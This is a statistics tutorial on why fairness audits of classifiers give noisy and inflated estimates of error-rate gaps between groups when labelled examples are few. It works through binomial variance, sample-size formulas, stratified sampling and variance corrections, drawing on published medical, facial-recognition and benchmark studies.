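# Estimating differences in error rates between groups from few labelled examples: sampling noise and weak priors

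## Group error rates and the labelled examples behind them

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as X-rays into "diseased" and "healthy" or loan applicants into "likely to repay" and "likely to default". An audit for group differences compares how often the classifier errs in two or more groups of people, usually defined by sex, age or ethnicity. The auditor needs labelled examples, which are cases whose correct answer is available from another source. A single label may require a biopsy or years of medical follow-up, and a small group may supply only a handful of labelled examples. The observed error rate in that group then depends heavily on which cases happened to enter the sample, and so does the observed difference between groups. A common remedy is to combine the counts with a weak prior, a mild starting assumption about which error rates are plausible. Whether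 this brings the estimated difference closer to the truth depends on the group sizes and the true error rates.

### The confusion matrix and its rates

In two-way classification, "positive" is the category the classifier is meant to detect, whether or not it is good news. Every labelled example falls into one of the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues, 2026) gives the count in each cell for a neural network that detects obstructive lung disease in chest X-rays. The correct labels came from spirometry, a breathing test.

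| Correct label | Network predicts no obstruction | Network predicts obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| No obstruction (1,655) | 1,186 true negatives | 469 false positives |
| Obstruction (1,618) | 489 false negatives | 1,129 true positives |

Accuracy is the share of all examples the classifier gets right, here (1,186 + 1,129) / 3,273, or 70.7%. The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of obstructed cases the network correctly flags, here 1,129 / 1,618, or 69.8%. The false positive rate is the share of unobstructed cases it wrongly flags, here 469 / 1,655, or 28.3%. Medical papers often report specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate.

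Each of these figures is a raw estimate, an observed proportion x/n. The group rate is the proportion an auditor would find with unlimited labelled examples from the group. The gap is the small group's rate minus the large group's. A positive gap in false positive rates means that false alarms are more frequent in the small group, whereas a positive gap in accuracy means that the classifier does better there. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) also sets up the problem as a difference, Δ = θ₁ − θ₀, where θ may be any of the three rates. An auditor can observe only the difference between the two raw estimates, not Δ.

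### Which examples count

The three rates have different denominators. A group's accuracy is calculated from all its labelled examples, but its false positive rate is calculated only from its actual negatives, the examples whose correct label is negative. A group can have far fewer actual negatives than examples. In the X-ray study, the smallest named ethnic group, patients whom the researchers classed as Black from their surnames, had 107 examinations. Of these, 51 showed obstruction, which leaves 56 actual negatives, compared with 822 for White patients. The specificities of 0.82 for Black patients and 0.67 for White patients give false positive rates of 18% and 33%, so the raw estimate of the gap is −15 points, in the small group's favour. But the 95% confidence interval for the small group's rate, a range of values compatible with the data, runs from 3% to 35%, which includes the White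 patients' 33%. Nashnoush and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

The true positive rate is estimated only from actual positives, and these are the scarce examples. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used records for 45,602 women, but only 723 had a cancer that could count towards sensitivity. In 25 of the 29 subgroups, fewer than 300 women had such a cancer. The subgroup whose mammograms came from Siemens machines included 2,347 women, but its sensitivity was estimated from 35 cases. The denominators are even smaller in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025), which tested the model on 324 images of skin lesions. It reports a sensitivity to melanoma of 100% for the lightest skin types and 43% for the darkest,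 with confidence intervals that match 5 melanomas out of 5 and 3 out of 7.

The denominator can even be zero, which leaves the raw estimate undefined. Using samples of 200 labelled examples from Adult, a widely used income dataset, Ji and colleagues could not compute the raw difference in true positive rate between racial groups because one group had no positive examples.

### A published comparison and an example audit

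Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, tested four apps on 102 photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. The photographs were divided evenly among three bands of skin tone, so each band had 34 images, only 17 of them benign. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, wrongly flagged 2 of the 17 benign lesions in the lightest band and 4 of the 17 in the darkest, giving specificities of 0.882 and 0.765. This difference of 12 percentage points comes from two photographs. Another app, Rash ID, wrongly flagged 6 of the 17 benign lesions in every band.

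The table of results by skin tone gives specificity to three decimal places but no counts, so a reader has to reconstruct them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends printing subgroup counts beside raw disparities and supports this with an experiment. A statistical test confirmed the same artificial gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120.

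In an invented audit, a classifier wrongly flags 40 of group A's 400 actual negatives and 4 of group B's 20. The raw estimates of the false positive rate are 10% for group A and 20% for group B, a gap of +10 percentage points. Group B's estimate depends only on those 20 negatives, whether the group has 30 labelled examples in total or 300.

An auditor might fail the classifier because the 10-point difference exceeds a fixed tolerance, such as 5 points. But if group B had three false positives instead of four, the difference would have been exactly 5 points and the classifier would have passed. With two, the difference would have been zero. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object to fixed tolerances because the same tolerance applies to a group of 10 and a group of 10,000. The auditor needs a model of how much a count like 4 out of 20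 varies by chance.

### The binomial model

Suppose the auditor draws n actual negatives at random from a group whose false positive rate is θ. Some cases may be much harder than others, but a case drawn at random still has probability θ of triggering a false alarm. If the draws are also independent, so that one outcome carries no information about the next once θ is fixed, the number X of false positives follows the binomial distribution:

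P(X = x) = C(n, x) · θˣ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n examples are false positives. Ji and colleagues use this model for accuracy, treating each labelled example as a draw that the classifier gets right or wrong.

In the example audit, suppose group B's true false positive rate is 10%, the same as the observed rate in group A. The formula then gives a 9% chance of exactly four false positives in 20 and a 13% chance of four or more. If the true rate is instead 30%, the chance of four or fewer is 24%. A count of four would therefore be unremarkable whether the two groups had the same false positive rate or rates 20 points apart, which is twice the raw estimate of the gap.

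In practice, labelled examples are often not independent, mostly because several come from one person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test for British police in which 401 volunteers each walked past the cameras about ten times. At one setting of the software there were seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 passes. Black women had the highest group rate, 0.83% against 0.17% overall. There were 60 people in that group, who made about 600 passes, but the published figures imply that all five of the group's alerts came from one woman. Those five alerts are much closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The laboratory therefore calculated a rate for each person, compared the averages over people, and found no statistically significant difference at that setting. Nashnoush and colleagues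 similarly accounted for repeated X-rays by resampling whole patients to compute their confidence intervals.

Pooled over all four skin apps, Shah and Agarwal's figures give 68 judgements of benign lesions in each band of skin tone. Each set of 68 comes from the same 17 photographs, and a lesion that one app misclassifies may well be misclassified by another. Treating the 68 judgements as independent would therefore overstate the evidence.

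A test on a few hundred people can still be useful. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated different software on the same 401 volunteers. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, and the difference between White subjects and the rest was too large to attribute to chance.

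### What makes an estimate good

An estimator is a rule that turns the data into a guess at an unknown quantity. For a false positive rate, one estimator is the number of false positives divided by the number of actual negatives. Another is 10%, whatever the data. This second rule is a useful example because it has no sampling noise, but it is wrong whenever the true rate isn't 10%.

Statisticians compare such rules by imagining that the auditor repeats the audit many times, with a fresh sample of the same size each time. The sampling variance is the variance of the estimates across these repetitions. The statistical bias is the average estimate minus the true value, and is unrelated to social bias. The raw estimate x/n has no statistical bias, because the average count over many samples is nθ, but its sampling variance is large in a group of 20. The fixed answer of 10% has no sampling variance,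 but it is statistically biased unless the true rate is 10%.

The mean squared error combines the two. It is the average squared distance between the estimate T and the true value θ. Write m for the average of T over repeated samples and split the error into two parts, T − θ = (T − m) + (m − θ). Squaring this gives three terms. The cross term, 2(T − m)(m − θ), averages to zero because T − m does, which leaves

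mean squared error = sampling variance + (statistical bias)²

Suppose the true rate for group B is 12%. The raw estimate's mean squared error is then its variance, θ(1 − θ)/n, or 0.0053, which corresponds to a typical error of about 7 points. The fixed answer ignores the data but is always off by only 2 points, so its mean squared error is much smaller, at 0.0004. If the true rate is 40%, the raw estimate is more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.012 against 0.09 for the fixed answer. An estimator with some statistical bias can therefore be more accurate than one with none, if the bias pulls towards a value near the truth. The same definitions apply to an estimate of the gap, with Δ in place of θ.

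### Frequentist and Bayesian estimates

For a frequentist, θ is a fixed unknown number and probabilities describe only the data. Frequentists choose procedures that perform well over repeated samples, for example by having low mean squared error. A Bayesian also assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ. The prior is the distribution over θ before seeing the data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each value is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed data under that value.

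A simple example for group B uses three candidate false positive rates, 10%, 20% and 30%, each with a prior probability of one third. Under the binomial model, the probability of exactly 4 false positives in 20 is 0.090, 0.218 and 0.130 respectively. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The posterior mean, the average of the candidate rates weighted by these probabilities, is 20.9%. Another analyst who starts with a probability of 80% on the 10% rate and splits the rest evenly ends with 67% on that rate from the same data. The prior hardly matters in group A, where 40 false positives in 400 lead both analysts to give the two higher rates a combined probability of less than one in a million.

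Real analyses allow every rate between 0 and 1. Ji and colleagues give each group's error rate a separate Beta(1,1) prior, which spreads the probability evenly over that range. They then draw many pairs of rates from the two posteriors and subtract one rate from the other in each pair, which gives a posterior distribution for the gap between the groups.

A posterior mean is also an estimator, since it turns counts into a number, so it has a sampling variance, a statistical bias and a mean squared error. If true rates across many audits followed the prior, no estimator would have a lower mean squared error on average than the posterior mean. At any one true rate, the prior may increase or reduce the error. Bayesian and raw estimates can be compared by their errors over repeated samples, and Ji and colleagues do this with real data. They take the difference between groups in a fully labelled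 test set as the truth, draw small labelled samples from that set, typically 100 times, and average the absolute error of each method. How accurate that reference difference is depends on the test set, which has 10,054 examples for Adult and 40 for Ricci, another dataset in the comparison.

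## How the number of labelled examples sets the noise in an estimated gap

With fixed denominators, the raw estimate of a gap has no statistical bias, so its error over repeated samples comes entirely from sampling variance. That variance depends on the error rates in the two groups and on the number of labelled examples in each, especially the smaller one. In the example audit, nearly all of the variance comes from group B, which has only 20 actual negatives.

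### The variance of the raw gap

Each actual negative scores 1 if the classifier wrongly flags it and 0 if not. The expected score is the false positive rate θ. A score of 1, which has probability θ, differs from θ by 1 − θ, and a score of 0 differs from it by θ. The variance of a single score is therefore θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ², which simplifies to θ(1 − θ). The variances of independent scores add, so the total over n examples has variance nθ(1 − θ). Dividing the total by n gives the estimated rate and divides the variance by n², so the estimated rate has variance θ(1 − θ)/n.

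The raw gap is the difference between two such rates. Because the groups consist of different people, chance errors in one group's rate carry no information about those in the other's, and the two variances add even though the rates are subtracted:

sampling variance of the raw gap = θA(1 − θA)/nA + θB(1 − θB)/nB

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sum for gaps in several other rates. The square root of this sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the raw gap and the true gap.

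Suppose both groups have a true false positive rate of 10%, so the true gap is zero. With 400 actual negatives in group A and 20 in group B, the groups contribute 0.09/400 = 0.000225 and 0.09/20 = 0.0045 to the variance of the estimated gap. Its standard error is 6.9 percentage points, and group B accounts for 95% of the variance. Adding 400 negatives to group A lowers the standard error only to 6.8 points, and even unlimited examples from group A would lower it only to 6.7. Adding 20 negatives to group B lowers it to 5.0.

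Roughly 95% of raw gaps fall within two standard errors of the true gap, so an auditor of these two identical groups should expect a raw gap between about −13 and +13 points, a range that includes the observed gap of +10. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

The noise also depends on the group's true rate, since θ(1 − θ) is largest at 50%. In a group of 20, the standard error of a single rate is 11 points when the true rate is 50% but only 2 points when it is 1%. The auditor doesn't know the true rates and has to put the observed ones into the formula, which can fail badly in a small group. If group B had no false positives, for example, its term would be zero.

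The formula also assumes independent examples. For the 56 actual negatives among Black patients in the X-ray study, it gives a range of about 8% to 28%. The published range, which allows for several X-rays of the same patient, is much wider, at 3% to 35%.

### Only 21 possible rates

A group of 20 can produce only 21 different observed rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. One more false positive in group B moves its rate, and the gap, by 5 points. In group A it would move them by a quarter of a point. The binomial formula gives the chance of each count in group B:

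| False positives in 20 | Observed rate | Chance if the true rate is 10% | Chance if the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12% | 4% |
| 1 | 5% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 10% | 29% | 23% |
| 3 | 15% | 19% | 24% |
| 4 | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 or more | 25% or more | 4% | 17% |

If the true rate is 10%, the observed rate matches it in only 29% of samples. In a quarter of samples it is off by at least 10 points, because the sample contains either no false positives (12%) or four or more (13%).

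The steps also make results depend on the exact size of the group. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, use "jaggedness" to describe how one additional example can noticeably change the distribution of an observed rate. Suppose an auditor applies the 5-point tolerance from the example audit and knows that group A's rate is 10%. With three false positives in group B, the classifier fails if the group has 19 actual negatives, since 3/19 is 15.8%, but passes if it has 20. If group B's true rate is also 10%, the chance of wrongly failing the classifier is 29% with 19 actual negatives, 13% with 20, and 15% with 21.

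### Gaps with the wrong sign

Noise of this size can make the disadvantaged group look like the favoured one. Suppose the true false positive rates are 10% in group A and 15% in group B, a gap of +5 points. The standard error is now 8.1 points, larger than the gap itself. In 18% of samples, group B has at most one false positive, so its observed rate is 5% or less and the raw gap is almost certain to be negative. If group B has exactly two, its observed rate is 10%, and the raw gap is negative if group A has more than 40 false positives and zero if it has exactly 40. Together, these cases give the raw gap the wrong sign in 28% of samples and make it exactly zero in another 1% or 2%.

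A quicker calculation treats the raw gap as normally distributed, following a bell curve centred on the true gap. The gap is 5/8.1, or 0.62, standard errors above zero, and 27% of a bell curve lies further than that below its centre. This is close to the exact answer even with 20 examples. The same approximation shows how the risk falls as group B grows while group A stays at 400:

| Actual negatives in group B | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a negative raw gap |
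|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.1 points | 27% |
| 50 | 5.3 points | 17% |
| 100 | 3.9 points | 10% |
| 200 | 2.9 points | 4% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 2% |

A larger true gap makes the wrong sign less likely. If group B's true error rate were 30%, a sample of 20 would give the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. Even an estimate with the correct sign may be too large, however, because small samples also tend to exaggerate the gap between groups.

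### Denominators that vary by chance

So far the group sizes have been fixed, but an auditor who labels a random sample of cases doesn't control how many come from each group, or how many of those are actual positives or negatives. If group B's 20 actual negatives came from 30 randomly chosen cases, another draw of 30 could easily have contained 17 or 23. This variation raises group B's term in the variance by only about 2%, but it becomes a problem when the expected count is only a few.

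Suppose an auditor labels 40 random cases from a population in which 15% belong to a minority and 25% of each group are actual positives. Each case has a probability of 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 of being a minority positive, so the sample contains 1.5 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.0375)⁴⁰, or 22%, and the minority's true positive rate is then undefined. Another 34% of samples contain exactly one, so the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%. The minority's accuracy is undefined far less often, because the chance that a sample contains nobody from the minority is only 0.15%.

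Undefined rates are common in real audits of this size. Ji and colleagues tried to calculate the raw gap in true positive rates for eight combinations of dataset and group attribute. Their results table has no figure for seven of the eight with 40 labels, four with 100 labels, and two with 200 labels.

Briscoe and colleagues count the confusion matrices in which a rate is undefined. The true positive rate is undefined when a group has no actual positives, and its n examples can then split between false positives and true negatives in n + 1 ways. With 20 examples, that is 21 of the 1,771 possible matrices. This count is a poor guide to the risk because the matrices are not equally likely. A group of 20 has no positives 0.3% of the time if a quarter of cases are positive, but 54% of the time if 3% are.

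When a group has no labelled positives, its true positive rate is undefined, and the value that software substitutes can matter more than the data. According to *sklearn.metrics.recall score*, a documentation page for the popular Python library scikit-learn, the function returns 0 by default in this case, with a warning. An auditor who misses the warning will conclude that the classifier overlooks every positive in the group. If the other group's rate is 90%, the raw gap becomes −90 points with no evidence to support it. Briscoe and colleagues avoided undefined values by adding a tiny constant to the counts. If every cell gets the same constant, a group with no positives is assigned a rate of 50%. They report that, as a result, the error in the estimated true positive rate at first rose with sample size, up to about eight examples. For most true rates, a fixed guess of 50% is closer on average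 than the 0% or 100% estimated from a single positive.

A rate can be defined and still rest on too few examples to be a reliable estimate. In *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients with this bowel disease would not respond to the drug infliximab, with non-response as the positive class. The validation set included four patients aged 40 and over, all non-responders, so the table leaves the specificity for that group blank. The model caught all four, but it missed both non-responders among patients under 16. The raw gap in true positive rates is therefore 100 percentage points, based on six patients. Over the whole validation set, the model caught 56% of non-responders. If that were the true rate in both age groups, the model would miss both of the younger non-responders 19% of the time and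 catch all four of the older ones 10% of the time. Jiang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about fairness from the comparison.

A minimum count prevents the undefined rates but leaves much of the noise. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), on the reproducibility of fairness audits, reports a group's error rates only if the group has at least 30 positives and 30 negatives. One comparison that meets this rule, for a model predicting hospital readmission of diabetes patients, has 43 positives in one racial group and 31 in the other. If both true positive rates are near 50%, the standard error of the gap is 12 points. The actual standard error is probably higher, because the positives are hospital stays from only 38 and 24 patients.

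### From 50 labels to 96,000

To show the effect of sample size, Ji and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 50, 100 and 200 labelled examples from fully labelled test sets and calculated the raw gap in true positive rates for each. They compared groups by gender in Adult, by age in a dataset of Portuguese bank customers, and by gender and by race in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. Many estimates were at least two or three times the true gap, and a relatively large share had the opposite sign. The spread narrowed with more labels but was still wide at 200.

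A sample of 200 labels gives a noisy estimate here because it contains few actual positives. Only 11% of the bank customers took up a term deposit, so the sample contains about 22 of them. The two age groups make up 45% and 55% of the customers, so if they take up deposits equally often, the positives split into about 10 and 12. For true positive rates near 50%, the variance formula gives a standard error of 21 points for the gap. A normally distributed estimate with that standard error is off by 17 points on average, which is also the average error that Ji and colleagues measured for the raw gap with a small neural network.

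They also simulated how many labels would be enough. The minority made up 20% of the population, 20% of each group were actual positives, and the true positive rates were 95% and 90%, a gap of 5 points. The target was a 95% chance that the raw gap would fall between 4 and 6 points. Over 10,000 simulated audits at each sample size, reaching that target took at least 96,000 labels.

This figure can be checked by hand. In a random sample of N labels, 0.04N are minority positives and 0.16N are majority positives. If the minority has the lower rate, the variance of the raw gap is

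0.90 × 0.10/(0.04N) + 0.95 × 0.05/(0.16N) = 2.55/N

For 95% of estimates to fall within 1 point of the true gap, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.01, which gives N ≈ 98,000. At the published 96,000 labels, the formula puts 94.8% of estimates within that range, and noise in 10,000 simulations could explain the small shortfall. The published number fits the case where the minority has the lower rate, since the requirement would be about 67,000 if the minority had the higher rate. Four-fifths of the labelled examples are actual negatives, which don't contribute to a true positive rate. Only about 3,800 of the 96,000 are minority positives, and they account for 88% of the variance.

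Ji and colleagues conclude that raw estimates are unreliable unless the labelled dataset is unrealistically large. Whether this holds depends on the precision the auditor wants. The number of labels required is inversely proportional to the square of the permitted error, so allowing an error of up to 5 points instead of 1 reduces it to a twenty-fifth, about 3,900. That would usually be enough to get the sign of the gap right, but not to determine whether the gap is nearer 2 points or 8. Most of the test sets in their study contain fewer than 3,900 examples.

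### How many labels a test needs

Auditors often want to know only whether a gap exists. The usual calculation fixes two probabilities in advance. The significance level is the chance of declaring a gap when there is none, typically 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size when it does exist, typically 80%. With equal numbers in both groups, the formula given by Singh and colleagues requires

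n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [θA(1 − θA) + θB(1 − θB)] / (θB − θA)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. To tell a false positive rate of 10% from one of 15%, the numerator is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) and the denominator is 0.0025, which gives 683. A common variant of the test gives 686, so the requirement is about 685 actual negatives per group. If three-quarters of the cases in each group are negative, the auditor has to label about 910 people from each to find them.

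The example audit, with 400 actual negatives in group A and 20 in group B, has only about a 9% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. More labels from group A would not be enough, because even if group A's rate were known exactly, group B would need about 400 actual negatives for 80% power. With 20, the audit would reach that power only if group B's true rate were at least roughly 41%, a gap of 31 points.

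A group may be so small that no result could be convincing evidence of a difference. Ferrara and colleagues calculate, for each group size, how extreme the observed rate must be before a test can reject equality. If half of the general population receives a negative decision, a group of four with the same underlying rate would all receive one by chance about 6% of the time, so even that result is not significant at the 5% level.

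The required sample also rises steeply as the gap shrinks. Singh and colleagues applied their formula to a model that predicts whether an American earns more than $50,000. Detecting an 11-point gap in true positive rates between Black and White people would take 1,379 labels in total, while a 3-point gap in specificity would take 6,540. Both figures are for a test of whether there is any gap at all. To show that the gap exceeds some tolerance, an auditor has to replace the gap in the formula with the gap minus the tolerance. For true false positive rates of 10% and 20%, about 200 actual negatives per group are enough to detect the gap, but showing that it is larger than 5 points takes about 785.

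Whether a test detects a gap therefore depends on group size as well as on the size of the gap. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated 16 medical prediction tasks and compared patients on 15 attributes, such as insurance status. They measured disparity as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. When they ranked the attributes by how often the disparity was statistically significant, the ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with the ranking by raw disparity. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each disparity by the smallest one that the test could reliably detect. The two attributes that never reached significance had the smallest adjusted disparities. An auditor who takes a non-significant result to mean that there is no gap will tend to clear classifiers for the groups with the fewest positives.

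### Labelling more of the small group

An auditor who knows each person's group before labelling can reduce this noise by choosing how many people to label from each group, which is called stratified sampling. In the example audit, splitting the same 420 actual negatives evenly between the two groups would cut the standard error from 6.9 points to 2.9 when both true rates are 10%.

The best split takes labels from each group in proportion to the standard deviation of that group's scores. Singh and colleagues derive this by minimising the total sample for a given power. For rates of 10% and 15%, this means taking 54% of the labels from group B, but an equal split is almost as efficient. If the minority is 15% of the population and three-quarters of all cases are negative, detecting this gap with 80% power requires about 1,810 labels with the best split, 1,820 with an equal split and 4,000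 with a random sample.

This rule resembles Neyman allocation, a standard method in survey sampling. The classical version, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, also multiplies each group's standard deviation by the group's size, because it aims to estimate an average over the whole population. If two groups make up 95% and 5% of the population and have similar standard deviations, it gives the small group about 5% of the labels, close to the 20 out of 420 in the example audit. A labelling plan that is ideal for measuring a classifier's overall accuracy can therefore be poor for measuring the gap.

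Neyman allocation also requires the standard deviations before labelling. *TS-Neyman* proposes learning them as labelling proceeds, while *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) estimates them from a model's predictions. In its experiments on overall performance, using these predicted values greatly improved the estimates on some tasks but made them worse than the baseline on others. For a gap between two groups, an equal split avoids most of this risk with almost no loss of precision.

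An auditor who stratifies by group still can't select people by their correct label, which is unknown until they have been labelled, so the number of actual positives varies by chance. Ji and colleagues also point out that stratifying might not always be possible and that the variance would still shrink slowly overall. In their simulation, an equal split between groups would reduce the number of labels required from about 98,000 to about 53,000.

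A dataset may also contain too few people from a group, however they are sampled. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses a dataset of 20,413 people from research on acute kidney injury. A random sample of 511 would include about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian participants. An auditor could raise those numbers by stratifying, but the full dataset has only 508 Asian participants, fewer than the 685 actual negatives needed to tell a false positive rate of 10% from one of 15%.

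## Why small samples make gaps look larger than they are

Over many repeated audits, the average raw gap equals the true gap. But audit reports seldom present the raw gap unchanged. They may drop its sign, pick out the best and worst of several groups, or mention only the statistically significant differences. Each of these makes the average reported gap too large, especially when one of the groups is small.

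### Dropping the sign

An auditor who says that two error rates "differ by 6 points", without saying which is higher, is reporting the absolute value of the gap. Suppose the true gap is zero and two audits measure gaps of −6 and +6 points. These gaps average to zero, which is correct, but their absolute values average to 6.

Jensen's inequality is the general rule behind this. A convex function is one whose graph never rises above a straight line joining two of its points, such as the V-shaped graph of the absolute value. For any convex function f, the average of f(D) is at least as large as f applied to the average of D. The raw gap D averages to the true gap Δ, so the average of |D| is at least |Δ|. If Δ is zero or positive, the excess has a simple form:

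average of |D| = Δ + 2 × average of max(−D, 0)

Taking the absolute value raises the average gap only through samples in which the raw gap is negative. With 400 actual negatives in group A, 20 in group B and a true false positive rate of 10% in both, the average absolute gap is 5.5 points, although the true gap is zero. If group B's true rate is 15%, the average is 7.4 points and the true gap is 5. If group B's true rate is 30%, negative raw gaps are rare, and the average is 20.1 points for a true gap of 20. The absolute value therefore overstates the gap most when the groups' true rates are similar.

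### The best and worst of many groups

With more than two groups, auditors often subtract the lowest observed rate from the highest. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate in each of ten groups and the auditor has 50 labelled examples from each. The standard error of each observed accuracy is 5.7 points. The highest of ten such estimates lies on average about 1.5 standard errors above the truth and the lowest about 1.5 below it, so the expected difference between best and worst is about 17 points. Dividing the same 500 examples more finely makes the difference larger:

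| Groups | Examples in each | Expected best-to-worst difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 3 points |
| 5 | 100 | 9 points |
| 10 | 50 | 17 points |
| 20 | 25 | 29 points |

Sampling noise distorts comparisons between attributes, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) point out in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. They imagine an auditor who compares 15 age bands and then 40 languages. If the auditor has 5,000 examples, divided evenly each time, and true accuracy is 90% in every group, the expected best-to-worst difference is about 6 points by age and 12 by language. They also simulated six summaries of group differences with between 5 and 150 groups, including the best-to-worst difference, which Microsoft's open-source toolkit Fairlearn uses, and the corresponding ratio. All six were too high on average.

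A very small group can determine the measured gap by itself. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested classifiers on 1,235 defendants from COMPAS, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. For one classifier, a measure of the largest gap between groups in true and false positive rates was 1.000, the highest possible value. Without the groups of fewer than 30 people, it was 0.296. The small groups also changed whether adjusting a second classifier's decision thresholds appeared to make it fairer. With all groups included, the largest gap in the share of people predicted positive widened from 55 to 71 percentage points, but among groups of at least 30 it narrowed from 39 to 19.

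Leaving out small groups excludes people whom Lum and colleagues describe as already marginalised. Small groups also become more common when an auditor combines attributes. In the simulated medical audit by Roy and colleagues, the largest gap was 27 points by race, 51 by insurance status and 70 by the two combined. The combination produced 14 groups, the smallest with about three actual positives. The simulation included real differences between patients, but an auditor couldn't tell from the raw 70-point gap how much of it was noise.

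The worst group's observed rate is misleading too. In the example with ten identical groups, the lowest observed accuracy averages 71%, but a fresh sample from the same group would average 80%. The corresponding error at the top of a ranking is called the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top scores on public leaderboards for 14 language model benchmarks were too high by 0.1 to 3.9 points, with the largest error on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. As a check, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The top model's two scores differed by an average of 2.4 points. A correction based on resampling the tasks reduced this difference to 0.7 points.

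An auditor can split the data in the same way, using one half to find the worst group and the other to estimate its error rate. This removes the selection effect, but a group of 50 then has only 25 examples left for the estimate, and the standard error rises from 5.7 to 8 points. Without such a split, a chart of selected groups can mislead. The audit toolbox *meval* (2025) chooses which subgroups to display by combining the rank of each gap's size with the rank of its p-value, a measure of how surprising the gap would be if the true rates were equal. This is meant to find the most interesting subgroups, but it also favours those whose samples happened to be extreme.

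### The variance across groups

Variance also summarises differences across many groups, and its error has an exact formula. Write the observed rate in group k as θₖ + eₖ, where θₖ is the true rate and eₖ is a chance error with mean zero and variance σₖ². The observed variance across K groups is the sum of squared deviations from the average observed rate, divided by K − 1. Each deviation has a true part, θₖ minus the average true rate, and a noise part, eₖ minus the average error ē. When the deviations are squared, the cross terms average to zero. The squared true parts, summed and divided by K − 1, give the true variance.

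For the noise parts, Σ(eₖ − ē)² equals Σeₖ² − Kē². The first term averages Σσₖ². Because the errors are independent, ē has variance Σσₖ²/K², so the second term averages Σσₖ²/K. The difference is Σσₖ² × (K − 1)/K, and dividing by K − 1 leaves Σσₖ²/K, the average of the groups' sampling variances. Therefore

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Lum and colleagues used this identity to correct the estimate by subtracting the average sampling variance, a method that dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran. They tested it in simulations with 100 groups and 5,000 examples. When every group has 50 examples and a true rate of 80%, the true variance is zero, but the expected observed variance is 0.0032, or a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. If group sizes range from 10 to 90, the expected observed variance rises to about 0.0044, because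 the smallest groups add the most noise. Noise matters much less when the true rates range from 10% to 90%, because it adds about 0.004 to a true variance of 0.055. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the corrected estimates were centred on the true variance in every scenario.

The correction is weaker for very small groups because it estimates sampling variance from the observed rates. A group with a single example has an observed rate of 0 or 1, so its estimated sampling variance is zero and the correction subtracts nothing. Many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult income dataset contain only one person. Lum and colleagues also replace negative estimates with zero, which reintroduces some upward bias when the true variance is close to zero.

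A further problem arises with intervals. The bootstrap is a common way to build one. The auditor draws new samples from the labelled examples in each group, with replacement, recalculates the variance each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each resampled rate contains the chance error of the original sample and a second error from the resampling. Its total variance is 2θ(1 − θ)/n − θ(1 − θ)/n², almost twice the original sampling variance, so subtracting the usual correction removes only about half of the noise. The "double-corrected" estimate that Lum and colleagues propose subtracts both parts. They measured how often each type of 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulated datasets:

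| Group sizes | True rates | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The first two methods therefore found a difference every time the groups were identical. The double-corrected intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time when the true rates differed, and more often than intended when the rates were equal.

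The choice of method also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The test set had about 14,650 people, but the smallest racial group made up 0.9% of it and the smallest age group 0.1%, or roughly 15 people. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero for both race and age, suggesting clear disparities. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data are compatible with equal true positive rates.

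### Reporting only significant gaps

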